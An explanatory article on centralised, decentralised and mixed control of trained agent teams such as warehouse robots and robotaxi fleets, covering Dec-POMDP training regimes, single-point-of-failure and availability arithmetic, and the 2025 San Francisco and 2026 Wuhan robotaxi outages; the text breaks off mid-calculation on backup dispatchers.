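# Centralised and decentralised control of learned agent teams, and the single point of failure

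## How a team of trained agents can be controlled

A multi-agent system is a group of robots, vehicles or computer programs that act in the same environment. In a team of trained agents, the members pursue a common goal and learn how to behave from experience or data instead of following hand-written rules. Warehouse robots, fleets of driverless taxis and groups of cooperating language-model programs can all work this way. One computer can decide what every member does next, each member can decide for itself, or the computer and the members can share the decisions. This choice affects how well the members work together and how the team fails. A computer that decides for everyone can become a single point of failure, a component with no substitute whose loss stops the whole system.

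In a small warehouse, for example, ten robots carry goods across a floor divided into a grid of cells, with fixed shelves and aisles that meet at crossings. At each time step, every robot moves one cell up, down, left or right, or waits. A dispatcher computer has a radio link to each robot, and the designers must choose how much to let it decide.

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026) simulates teams of 20 to 100 robots with the same five moves as this simple example. Real warehouses already divide decisions between a central server and the robots. According to Runestone Academy's *Introduction to Multi-Agent Systems and Communication Paradigms*, a central server at Amazon assigns tasks to the drive units and schedules their passage through intersections, while each unit uses its own proximity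 sensors to stop for unexpected obstacles without waiting for the server.

### Agents, policies and the team's reward

Each robot is an agent, meaning that it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Its observation is the information it receives at one moment, such as its own position, its destination and whatever stands within a few cells. Its policy is the trained rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed into an action. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the agents try out actions, receive a numerical score (the reward), and adjust their networks so that actions that led to a high score become more likely.

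The joint action is the combination of moves that all ten robots make at one tick. If each robot has five possible moves, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, joint actions. Twenty robots would have about 95 trillion.

In a cooperative team, all members receive the same reward. Sun and colleagues calculate this reward by scoring each robot at every step and averaging the scores. A robot gains points for getting closer to its destination and a bonus when it first arrives, and it loses points for a collision and for every step on which its task is unfinished. A robot that waits at a crossing to let another through loses a step, but the average may rise, and the waiting robot receives that average too. The drawback is that a shared reward does not show whose move earned it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. This problem is worse when rewards are rare, as in *MARL Warehouse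 Robots* (2025), where the team earns them through deliveries.

### A team that sees only part of its world

The standard mathematical model of such a team carries the unwieldy name decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds a book-length treatment on it, and the warehouse fits it directly. One tick of the clock runs as follows:

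1. The floor is in some state $s$, which includes the position of every robot and every load. No robot observes all of it.
2. Robot $i$ has a history $h_i$, the record of its own past observations and actions. Its policy picks a move from that history: $a_i = \pi_i(h_i)$.
3. The ten moves form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_{10})$, and the floor passes to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$.
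4. The team receives one reward, $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, and each robot receives a fresh observation, which may be noisy.

The goal of training is to find the set of ten policies with the highest expected total reward, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" in the name means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. "Partially observable" and "decentralised" refer to the second step, where each robot must act on its own incomplete record.

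A policy may need an agent's past observations as well as its current one. Suppose robot 3 saw robot 7 turn into an aisle two ticks ago, and a shelf now blocks the view. A policy that used only the current observation would have no information about robot 7 and might send robot 3 into the same aisle. Amato warns that such memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

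With a dispatcher, the floor and the reward stay the same, but a single policy maps all ten histories to all ten moves: $\pi(h_1, \dots, h_{10}) = (a_1, \dots, a_{10})$. Robot 3's move can then depend on what robot 7 has observed, which separate policies allow only if robot 7 sends a message. A dispatcher could also copy anything that ten separate policies can do, so with perfect links and unlimited computing power, the best dispatcher never does worse than the best separate policies.

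The dispatcher's advantage disappears if every robot can observe the entire floor, or if the robots can exchange all their observations instantly, without noise and with no penalty for communicating. In either case, each robot could run its own copy of the dispatcher's policy and take the action the policy assigns to it. Real teams fully meet neither condition, and arguments about central and separate control are largely about how far short they fall.

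Separate control is also harder to plan for. Amato gives worst-case results for finding the best plan over a fixed number of steps. The work grows polynomially with the size of the problem if the planner always knows the state, roughly exponentially for one planner with incomplete information, and roughly doubly exponentially for a Dec-POMDP. The Dec-POMDP is harder because the planner must find policies that work together even though no agent can react to the others' information. Nobody solves realistic cases exactly, so researchers train approximations, using methods that differ in what information they allow during training.

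### Training and running are separate questions

"Centralised" can describe how a team's policies are trained or how decisions are made once the team is at work, a phase called execution. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) defines training as centralised if the agents need information from one another to update their policies, and execution as centralised if they need outside information to act. Researchers use three of the four possible combinations.

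In central training and execution (CTE, or CTCE in some papers), the dispatcher controls the team in both phases. It collects ten histories, picks ten moves, sends them out and collects ten new observations, while a learning algorithm improves its single policy. In principle, any method for training one agent will work, because the team has become one agent with a very large set of actions. AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, controls all its units through one agent.

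Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the most common regime. The ten robots learn together, typically in a simulator that gives the learning algorithm access to everything, and then each acts on a policy that needs only its own history. Many versions use a critic, a second network that estimates how well the team is doing. As *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) explains, the critic can use all the robots' observations during training, but the deployed robot needs only the policy. The idea predates reinforcement learning. From the 1950s onward, work on team decisions derived one solution for the whole team and then gave each member its part. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE, and counts any method that learns from information or coordination that is unavailable during execution.

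In fully decentralised training and execution (DTE, or DTDE), each robot learns from its own observations and actions plus the team reward, treating the other nine as part of its environment. A fleet has to learn this way when no joint training phase is available, for instance when the robots must learn while they work. Learning is difficult because the environment keeps changing as the other nine learn too. Amato points out that most of these methods also implicitly assume that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time.

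The labels are easy to misapply. The Multi-Agent Transformer is a network that picks the agents' moves one after another, taking the earlier moves into account. As Amato notes, it requires centralised execution, because each agent's move depends on the others' observations and choices, yet papers often describe it as a CTDE method. A warehouse that ran it would need its dispatcher at all times. A second mistake concerns parameter sharing, in which all ten robots use copies of one network that learned from the data of all ten. Amato classes such teams as CTDE, because the common network is a central element of the training, even though each robot then decides alone. Researchers sometimes present them as independent learners instead.

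Only centralised control during execution directly makes a team dependent on a central component. A warehouse is unaffected if the simulator used to train its agents breaks down a year after training, but it may stop as soon as its dispatcher fails. The separation between training and execution is clearest in teams of language-model agents, because developers usually assemble them from already trained models and then choose how the team will run.

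### Who sends messages to whom

Once a team is running, its communication links largely determine how much it depends on any one component. In the simplest pattern, called a star, every message passes through one node, here the dispatcher. Each of the ten robots reports to the dispatcher and receives its move from it, so there are ten two-way links and none between robots.

In a peer-to-peer pattern, robots exchange messages directly and none has a special role. If every robot sends its information to every other, ten robots send 90 messages per tick and 100 robots send 9,900, so many teams let robots message only their neighbours. This still counts as decentralised execution. *Resilient robot teams* (Bossens, Ramchurn and Tarapore, 2022) describes decentralised control as each robot controlling its own actuators and outgoing messages based on local sensor data and incoming messages. It also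 describes implicit communication, which needs no radio. A robot changes the environment, by gesturing or by putting down an object as a sign, and other robots notice.

The third pattern divides the team into groups, each with its own coordinator. The ten robots might split into two groups of five, with a small dispatcher for each group and a link between the two dispatchers. Sun and colleagues build their teams like this, with four groups and no coordinator above them, so control is central only within each group. They calculate that if a group passes on each robot's information once to every other group, $N$ robots in $Z$ groups send at most $N(Z-1)$ such items per step, against $N(N-1)$ when every robot informs every other. For 100 robots in four groups that is 300 items instead of 9,900, though the figure leaves out the reports that robots make to their own coordinator. Arrangements like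 this, between a single dispatcher and none, are called mixed control.

The same layouts appear outside robotics. In teams of language-model agents, the central node is a language model called the orchestrator, which hands out subtasks, exchanges findings with the workers over several rounds and writes the final answer. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares four layouts: agents with no links, agents that share findings with all peers between rounds, an orchestrator with workers, and a hybrid that adds direct links between the workers. In wireless networks that double as sensors, the central node may be a base station or a regional controller. A review of that field, *When Agentic AI Meets Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026), cautions that a pattern of links determines only where coordination decisions could take place. In most of the peer-to-peer schemes it covers, the agents optimise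 a shared reward that the designers fixed in advance, without negotiating.

### What can go wrong

Khalastchi and Kalech (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems*, list malfunctions of single robots, communication failures, software errors, overloaded processors and faulty plans among the ways robot teams fail. *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025) separates temporary disruptions, such as a sensor outage or a delayed message, from permanent ones, such as a dead battery or the loss of a robot. Most of the faults that matter to the choice of control fall into five types: a member breaks, a communication link fails, the coordinator stops, the coordinator is overloaded, or a component keeps working but gives wrong output. The effects of each type differ between the versions of the warehouse.

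| Fault | One dispatcher (CTE) | Ten separate policies (CTDE or DTE) | Two groups of five (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot breaks | The dispatcher can reassign its work, once it detects the loss | The other nine carry on, but must adapt without instructions | The group's coordinator can reassign its work |
| A link drops | The robot at the other end receives no moves, and the dispatcher loses its observations | No effect if the policies use no messages; otherwise robots act on less information | Inside a group, as with one dispatcher; between groups, each coordinator must guess what the other group is doing |
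| The coordinator stops | All ten robots lose their instructions | Cannot occur | Five robots lose their instructions |
| The coordinator is overloaded | Moves for all ten arrive late or are poor | Cannot occur | Less likely, with half the robots per coordinator |
| A component gives wrong output | A dispatcher error can reach all ten at once | One robot errs, unless the others share the flaw or act on its messages | A coordinator's error reaches five directly, and the rest through messages |

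The designer must decide what a robot does when its instructions stop, which the table does not cover. Waiting is the natural default on a warehouse floor. Sun and colleagues make all robots in a group wait whenever their safety check finds no acceptable combination of moves for the group. But a waiting robot still occupies a cell, so if one group's coordinator stops, its five robots may block the aisles for the other five.

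An overloaded dispatcher, unlike one that has stopped, keeps sending moves. It may base them on positions that the robots left several ticks ago, or search only a small fraction of the 9.8 million joint actions before the next tick. A group of five robots has 3,125 joint actions, and a single robot has five moves. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of language-model teams, lists both limits on scaling and possible single points of failure as the drawbacks of a single orchestrator when the number of agents grows.

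Separate control by itself protects least against wrong output. If the ten robots run copies of one network, they will all handle the same situations badly. When one flaw disables many components at once, it is called a common-cause failure, and it can happen without a dispatcher. Robots that learned separately are less likely to make identical mistakes, though they may still share sensors and software.

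Errors can also spread from robot to robot. Khalastchi and Kalech describe a swarm of simple robots that search for a survivor with no central control. The robot that finds the survivor lights a beacon, and its neighbours pass on their distance from it so that the others can follow these distances to the beacon. A robot that cannot move hardly affects the search, but one that lights its beacon by mistake sends the swarm to the wrong place.

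## How a central coordinator becomes a single point of failure

The warehouse dispatcher is a single point of failure if all ten robots cannot work without it and nothing else can do its job. Engineers look for such components by checking, for each part, whether the rest of the system could work without it. The warehouse team can work without any one robot or its radio, but it needs the dispatcher, the access point that relays the dispatcher's messages, and the power supply that feeds both. A team with one coordinator therefore usually has several single points of failure.

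### Four ways to lose the whole team

The simplest failure is a crash. If the program halts or the computer loses power, no robot receives a move at the next tick. Restarting the computer may take a minute, but the team can take longer to recover. The dispatcher uses the histories of all ten robots to choose moves, and if it kept the only copy, it restarts with only the current observations. If robot 7 passed a fallen pallet ten minutes earlier, the dispatcher no longer has that observation and may route other robots into the blocked aisle.

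A cut link stops the robots even though they and the dispatcher still work. If one robot's radio fails, only that robot stops, but if the shared access point fails, all ten do. A robot stops receiving moves whether the link is cut or the dispatcher has crashed. It cannot tell which has happened, so the designers' rule for missing moves has to suit both cases.

Overload makes the dispatcher's moves late or poor. Unlike a crash, which can come at any time, overload tends to come when something unusual happens to many robots at once, which is also when they most need the dispatcher.

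The fourth way is for the dispatcher to keep working but send wrong commands. Suppose a map update places a crossing one cell too far to the left. Every robot bound for that crossing then goes to the wrong cell. Staff can detect a dispatcher crash from the missing messages, but they may notice a wrong command only from what the robots do. A spare dispatcher with the same software and map would make the same mistake. Checks on board each robot, like the proximity sensors on Amazon's drive units, help more. They can prevent collisions, but they cannot stop robots from taking their loads to the wrong place.

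### What an unreliable dispatcher costs

Availability, the fraction of time that a component works, puts a number on crashes and cut links. If a component runs for $U$ hours on average between failures and takes $D$ hours to restore, its availability is $U/(U+D)$. The figures in the rest of this example are illustrative. A dispatcher that runs for 199 hours and then needs an hour of repair has an availability of 99.5%. A year has 8,760 hours, so the dispatcher is out of action for

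$$0.005 \times 8760 = 43.8 \text{ hours,}$$

and all ten robots stand still for about 44 hours a year.

Now remove the dispatcher and let each robot act on its own policy. Give each robot an availability of only 98%, which means about 175 hours of downtime a year, four times as much as the dispatcher had. Suppose also that seven robots can keep up with the orders, so that the warehouse is in trouble only when four or more are down at once. (Experiments that deliberately disable robots or their parts test how well the remaining robots cope.) If the robots fail independently, the chance that exactly $k$ of them are down at a given moment is

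$$P(k) = \binom{10}{k}\, 0.02^{k}\, 0.98^{10-k}.$$

All ten robots work 81.7% of the time, exactly one is down 16.7% of the time, two are down 1.5% of the time, and three are down 0.08% of the time. Four or more are down 0.00305% of the time, or about 16 minutes a year. A single dispatcher would need an availability of roughly 99.997% to keep its downtime that low, so designers who want one often add backup coordinators.

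The contrast between 44 hours and 16 minutes makes the dispatcher look worse than it is. Robots break down with or without a dispatcher, so each is idle for about 218 hours a year with one and 175 hours without, a difference of only 0.5% of the year. If central planning made the robots even 1% more productive, the warehouse would move more goods with the unreliable dispatcher than without it.

The dispatcher's main drawback is that all the robots lose the same 44 hours. A warehouse can often make up the lost work the next day, so the harm may be small. It is much greater where a stopped machine gets in other people's way, as a car does on a busy road.

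### When separate robots fail together

The figure of 16 minutes depends on the assumption that the robots fail independently. Suppose they also have a common-cause failure, one fault that disables all ten at once, for 0.5% of the time. It could be a bad software update, an expired security certificate or a cleaning fluid that clouds the one model of camera they all carry. Four or more robots are then down for

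$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0000305 \approx 0.00503$$

of the year, which is 44 hours again. The calculation is the same as for the dispatcher, because in both cases one thing has to work before any robot can.

| Illustrative team of ten robots, each available 98% of the time | Four or more down, per year | All ten down, per year | Average downtime of one robot, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher available 99.5% of the time | 44 hours | 44 hours | 218 hours |
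| No dispatcher, independent faults only | 16 minutes | Practically never | 175 hours |
| No dispatcher, plus a common fault 0.5% of the time | 44 hours | 44 hours | 218 hours |

Better robots would barely change the third row. Raising each robot's own availability from 98% to 99% cuts the downtime caused by independent faults from 16 minutes to about one minute a year, but the 44 hours caused by the common fault remain. Even if the common fault were ten times rarer, it would cause 4.4 hours of downtime a year, about sixteen times as much as all the independent faults together at 98% availability.

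Removing the central dispatcher prevents team-wide stops only if the designers also deal with the other things the robots share. Robots in trained teams often run copies of one network and receive updates from one server. A dead robot can also stop the robots behind it by blocking an aisle.

### When a shared service falls behind

Availability misses overload, because an overloaded service is running the whole time. A simple queue shows the effect. Imagine a large fleet of cars that drive themselves but ask human staff for help when the software is unsure. These numbers are illustrative too. Requests arrive at 60 a minute and the staff can answer 40 a minute, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute:

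$$Q(t) = (60 - 40)\,t, \qquad Q(30) = 600.$$

After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait 15 minutes for an answer. If requests then fall to 30 a minute, the staff reduce the backlog by only ten a minute and need another hour to clear it, so half an hour of excess demand causes an hour and a half of delays.

This estimate assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. But in traffic, a waiting car blocks the cars behind it, and some of those will also ask for help. If every 20 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute, the backlog follows $Q(t) = 400\,(e^{t/20} - 1)$ and reaches about 1,400 after half an hour. The size of the fleet limits this growth, since a waiting car sends no further requests.

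A staff that copes on ordinary days can still fall behind in this way. Requests are usually roughly independent. For example, one car meets a badly parked lorry, and later another meets a police officer directing traffic by hand. An event in the cars' surroundings that confuses all of them at once makes them request help at the same time, which overloads the service they share even though no car or server has broken down.

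### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, went through such an event in San Francisco when a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about 30% of the city and traffic lights went dark. Each car's onboard system makes its driving decisions, so the fleet has decentralised execution in the sense used here. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may occasionally ask for confirmation before going. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* describes a "fleet response" team of people who answer the software's questions.

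The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the staff fell behind. Waymo acknowledges that some answers came late and added to the congestion. Videos showed cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on. The company eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service a day later.

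According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders removed at least two of the cars themselves. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

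At the hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline that first responders, such as ambulance crews, would use to get a car out of their way. City officials said that one response took almost an hour.

The number of cars that stalled is less clear. SFCTA reports over 1,500, but Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000. The larger figure may count stops, with some cars stopping more than once. Waymo also declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car, or how long the disabled cars blocked traffic. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the company had too few staff for any large emergency or whether this one was exceptional.

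Waymo itself gave the explanation that staff could not keep up. Before it did, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* had listed several possible causes. The power cut might have taken down the wireless links, the cars might have rejected every suggestion from remote staff, or a poor system for sorting and assigning requests might have made delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo's account best fits the third possibility but does not rule out the second. The second would be a drawback of the onboard check described above, because a car that can refuse bad commands can also refuse good ones.

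Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, also noticed that some of the stranded cars were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every car as independent. A coordinator that could see the whole jam could have worked out which car to move first, so this detail is evidence for more central control, although the case otherwise shows the danger of a shared service.

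Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. The company said that its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment, and that it was now sending all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Gioino reports that the company has since shipped a software update. In the illustrative queue, reducing requests means lowering the rate of 60 a minute, which works as well as hiring if the rate falls below 40. Waymo also told the hearing that it had created a system to handle the most urgent problems first and had given its hotline dispatchers more training.

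The update makes the cars less dependent on the staff, but it reaches the whole fleet through one channel, so a mistake in it would too. The order to pull over and park was probably right that day, but a wrong order could have reached every car the same way.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, a fleet in the Chinese city of Wuhan stopped more abruptly. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, had its largest fleet there, with over 1,000 cars according to heise's *System failure at Baidu stops robotaxis on the street in Wuhan*. On the evening of 31 March, cars got stuck in the middle of roads. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused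 by 'system failure', police say* (2026). If that is roughly right, about a tenth of the fleet stopped. The reports do not establish whether the fault spared the other cars or whether many of them were off the road.

Passengers could open the doors, but some stayed inside because of the heavy traffic around them, a few for nearly two hours, according to local media. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles hitting the stopped cars. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang interviewed a passenger whose car had stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. His repeated calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about half an hour a recorded message in the car blamed a "network issue". The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) that another passenger's emergency calls kept cutting off and that it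 took more than 20 attempts to reach the company's hotline.

Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. "System failure" could describe any of the four ways of losing a team. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's backend was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The recorded message is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence of a cause, and Zhu was giving an outsider's opinion. Some later articles state the cause more firmly. In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributed the accident to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud platform, without naming an official source.

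No official finding supports that. On 2 April a Wuhan transport bureau official said the authorities would publish their conclusions, according to the Chinese finance site 金融科技日报 in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). By late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu still had not done so in early September.

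The timing does rule out coincidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 cars broke down in its lane once every hundred days, independently of the others. The city would see ten breakdowns a day, or about one in any three-hour period. A hundred in one evening would be all but impossible, so something the cars shared must have failed, possibly a server, a network, a software version or a command that reached all of them. Without the investigators' findings, outsiders can't tell which it was, or whether a central coordinator was involved.

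On 14 April, three Chinese ministries told local governments across the country to inspect their road-testing programmes and strengthen their emergency response, according to CGTN's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). By the end of the month, the government had also stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities.

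Baidu's service in Wuhan stayed suspended during the investigation. After an industry-wide review ended in late June, some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. In early August, passengers could again call Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts. The licence freeze also applied to Baidu's competitors, although the outage had affected only Apollo Go cars. The competitors' existing services kept running.

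### What a car should do when no answer comes

Both fleets left cars standing in traffic. Stopping is a sensible default for a single car when its software has low confidence, because one stopped car is a small obstacle and a technician can fetch it. When a hundred cars follow this rule on the same evening, they block the roads that the technicians need.

Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition", the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip, needs a minimum standard. He says a car arguably falls short of Level 4, the grade of automation in which no human has to step in, if it waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not. On that view, a fleet that depends on a shared service can still qualify as Level 4, as long as each car can get out of the way without the service.

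China has moved towards such a requirement. The June draft of its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated cars said that when communication is unstable or remote help fails, the car must handle the situation with its own systems, according to 凤凰网. The government published the final standard in July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It sets out when a car must begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre and how to carry it out, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). In the United States, experts have asked for more capacity in the shared service. After the San Francisco blackout, the robotics researcher Missy Cummings told Insurance Journal that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and the computer engineer Philip Koopman both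 wanted extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size.

Shanghai's rules of October 2026 require one remote safety officer for each driverless car by default, and allow up to three cars per officer with official approval, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide that its compiler built with language models and calls non-authoritative. An operator must also send someone to an immobilised car within 15 minutes. With three cars per officer and one minute per answer, every car would have an answer within three minutes, even if all the cars in the city asked at once. But the operator would have to add officers in proportion to its fleet, which removes much of the saving from having no drivers.

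## The case for a central coordinator

The outages in San Francisco and Wuhan show what a fleet can lose by depending on a shared service. Companies that run large warehouse fleets accept a similar dependence in order to plan centrally. The basic argument for central planning is that a coordinator with all the robots' information can do anything they could do separately, and sometimes more.

### The inclusion argument

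Take any ten separate policies, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_{10}$. The warehouse dispatcher can collect all ten histories, work out which move each policy would choose, and send out those moves:

$$\pi(h_1, \dots, h_{10}) = (\pi_1(h_1), \dots, \pi_{10}(h_{10})).$$

Every set of separate policies is therefore also a possible policy for the dispatcher. The dispatcher has others too, such as those in which robot 3's move depends on what robot 7 has just seen. The best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best option in any smaller set inside it, so

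$$V^*_{\text{separate}} \le V^*_{\text{central}},$$

where $V^*$ is the highest expected total reward that each arrangement can reach.

*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) considers teams whose members have their own observations at once but learn everyone else's $k$ steps late. It proves that the best achievable value with a delay of $k$ steps is never lower than with a delay of $k+1$. A team with no delay amounts to one central controller, so its best value is at least as high as that of any team with a delay. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) uses the central controller's value as an upper bound to narrow the search for the best separate policies.

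The argument assumes that agents can communicate without penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), point out that agents do best by communicating constantly if messages carry no penalty and reveal the full state. When there is a penalty, agents must plan when to send messages, and the dispatcher's better moves may not justify ten reports per tick.

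Communication must also be instant. A dispatcher working from observations two ticks old cannot copy the separate policies, because each robot's policy uses its latest observation. If a box falls in front of robot 3, the robot's own policy can stop it at the next tick, while the delayed dispatcher keeps sending it forward. The delayed teams in the theorem avoid this problem only because each member still acts on its own latest observations.

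A central controller also needs reliable links. *Task-Oriented Data Compression for Multi-Agent Communications Over Bit-Budgeted Channels* (2020) treats a perfectly connected central controller as the upper limit on performance, but as practical only for teams with a permanent link of unlimited capacity.

Finally, the dispatcher needs enough computing power to search the joint actions. The inequality compares the best possible plans, but a dispatcher that runs out of time may choose a worse plan than separate policies would have followed.

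### Two robots and two doors

Suppose a wall with two doors divides the warehouse floor. Robots 1 and 2 reach the wall at the same tick, both doors are equally good, and each door lets only one robot through at a time. The team scores 1 if the robots pick different doors and 0 if they pick the same one.

| | Robot 2 goes left | Robot 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes left | 0 | 1 |
| Robot 1 goes right | 1 | 0 |

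If robot 1 goes left with probability $p$ and robot 2 with probability $q$, they clash with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Suppose two robots must go through different doors, and each independently chooses the first of two doors, with probabilities $p$ and $q$. They choose the same door with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Two copies of the same network that receive the same observation have $p = q$, so this probability becomes $\tfrac{1}{2} + 2(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$. Its minimum is one half, which they reach when both toss a fair coin. With ten robots and ten doors, independent, uniformly random choices would send every robot to a different door only 0.036% of the time.

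One instruction from the dispatcher, "robot 1 left, robot 2 right", removes the clash completely.

But the robots could coordinate without a dispatcher by following the same fixed rule on every trip, provided that each knows which robot it is. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis prove that a team always has at least one best set of separate policies with no random choices, so the robots don't need to toss coins. A signal that both can see, such as a light beside the doors, would also coordinate them. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) proves that, from a given starting state, agents with enough extra internal memory can do at least as well without the signal.

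The dispatcher has a lasting advantage when the best choice depends on something only one robot can observe. Suppose a pallet blocks the left door on one trip in ten, and only robot 2 can see it. Under the convention, robot 1 drives to the blocked door on those trips. The dispatcher receives robot 2's observation, so it can send both robots through the right door in turn. A message from robot 2 to robot 1 would achieve the same, so the example supports sharing information, and a dispatcher is one way to do that.

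The robots must also share the same convention. If a software update reverses the rule and reaches robot 1 but not robot 2, both robots will choose the right door every time, which is worse than tossing coins. With a dispatcher, the robots only have to follow its instructions and don't need to agree on a rule beforehand.

### One place to check, enforce and stop

A coordinator also gives designers a single place to put rules. Ingenia's *Hives of activity* describes how this works at Ocado, the British company that builds automated grocery warehouses. Its robots run on top of a storage grid, and each needs clearance before it moves to a new position. When a robot leaves a square, it reports that the square is free, and another robot may enter only after that report. If a robot breaks down, it never sends the report, so the others stay out of its square.

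Cao (2026), in *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution*, takes the idea further with a central planner for fleets that mix forklifts, mobile manipulators and small shelf-carrying robots. The planner calculates the area of floor that each planned move will sweep, including a safety margin. If two areas overlap, it makes the second robot wait until the first has finished its move. If a person blocks the first robot, the planner can reverse the order, as long as neither robot has begun its move. Cao proves that no robots in the fleet collide or deadlock if they all keep to the planner's order and the original paths were feasible.

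The same central position also makes it easier to check work. The dispatcher can compare each robot's reports with the plan and notice that a load never arrived. Orchestrators that review the answers of other language-model agents do a similar job.

A central coordinator also makes the team simpler to stop. In the demonstration fleet of *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025), the robots execute actions that a server sends, and an operator can pause the whole fleet from one screen. If the server sends only a few moves at a time, a robot that loses contact runs out of moves and stops, whereas a robot acting on its own policy carries on until a stop order reaches it.

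### Central planners in use

Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and that its fleet spanned more than 300 facilities. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) reports that the company's warehouse robots receive their tasks from a centralised coordinator.

DeepFleet is a set of neural networks that Amazon trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots. Amazon said in its announcement that DeepFleet would coordinate the fleet and improve travel time by 10%. The paper tests only how well the networks predict robot movements in a warehouse over the next 60 seconds, so its experiments do not check the company's 10% projection.

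One of its findings counts slightly against the need for a view of the whole floor. A network that saw only the 30 nearest robots predicted robots' positions with an average error of 8.7 metres. The error was 16.1 metres for a network that also saw the whole floor and had almost nine times as many parameters, though this network was better at predicting when robots would load and unload. The comparison is rough because the smaller network had about seven times as much training data, but it suggests that most of what affects a robot over the next minute is nearby.

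Ocado's planner is in closer contact with its robots. Its software communicates with them ten times a second and revises the plan as orders come in, so a robot may receive a new mission halfway through a journey. The company has more than 17,000 robots across its warehouses, with hundreds or thousands working together at a site (Ocado Group, 2026).

Cao's planner ran a real warehouse with 100 robots for three days, completing about 30,000 tasks. It revised the plan every ten seconds, and the path planning took between 0.7 and 1.8 seconds each time. In a simulation with 300 robots, a competing industrial scheduler completed about 30% fewer tasks per minute than Cao's planner. Even Sun and colleagues, whose method has no coordinator for the whole team, credit central planners with strong performance in large warehouses. They object that the information and computation such planners need grow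 with the team.

These systems show that central control works at scale, but they provide less evidence about trained coordinators. Cao's planner is a search algorithm, not a learned policy. Warehouses also suit central control unusually well because one company owns the floor, the robots and the radio network, whereas a robotaxi operator owns only the cars.

### Backup coordinators

Engineers address the fragility of a central coordinator with redundancy, meaning spares that can take over if it fails. Warehouse companies already use redundant machines. Symbotic, an American maker of warehouse automation, says in its fiscal 2025 annual report that its design "reduces single points of failure" by using many interchangeable robots, lifts and palletising cells. The list does not include the software that coordinates them, but the same approach can protect a coordinator.

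Suppose the warehouse installs a second dispatcher that also works 99.5% of the time, and that either one can run the floor alone. If they fail independently, both are down for

$$0.005 \times 0.005 = 0.000025$$

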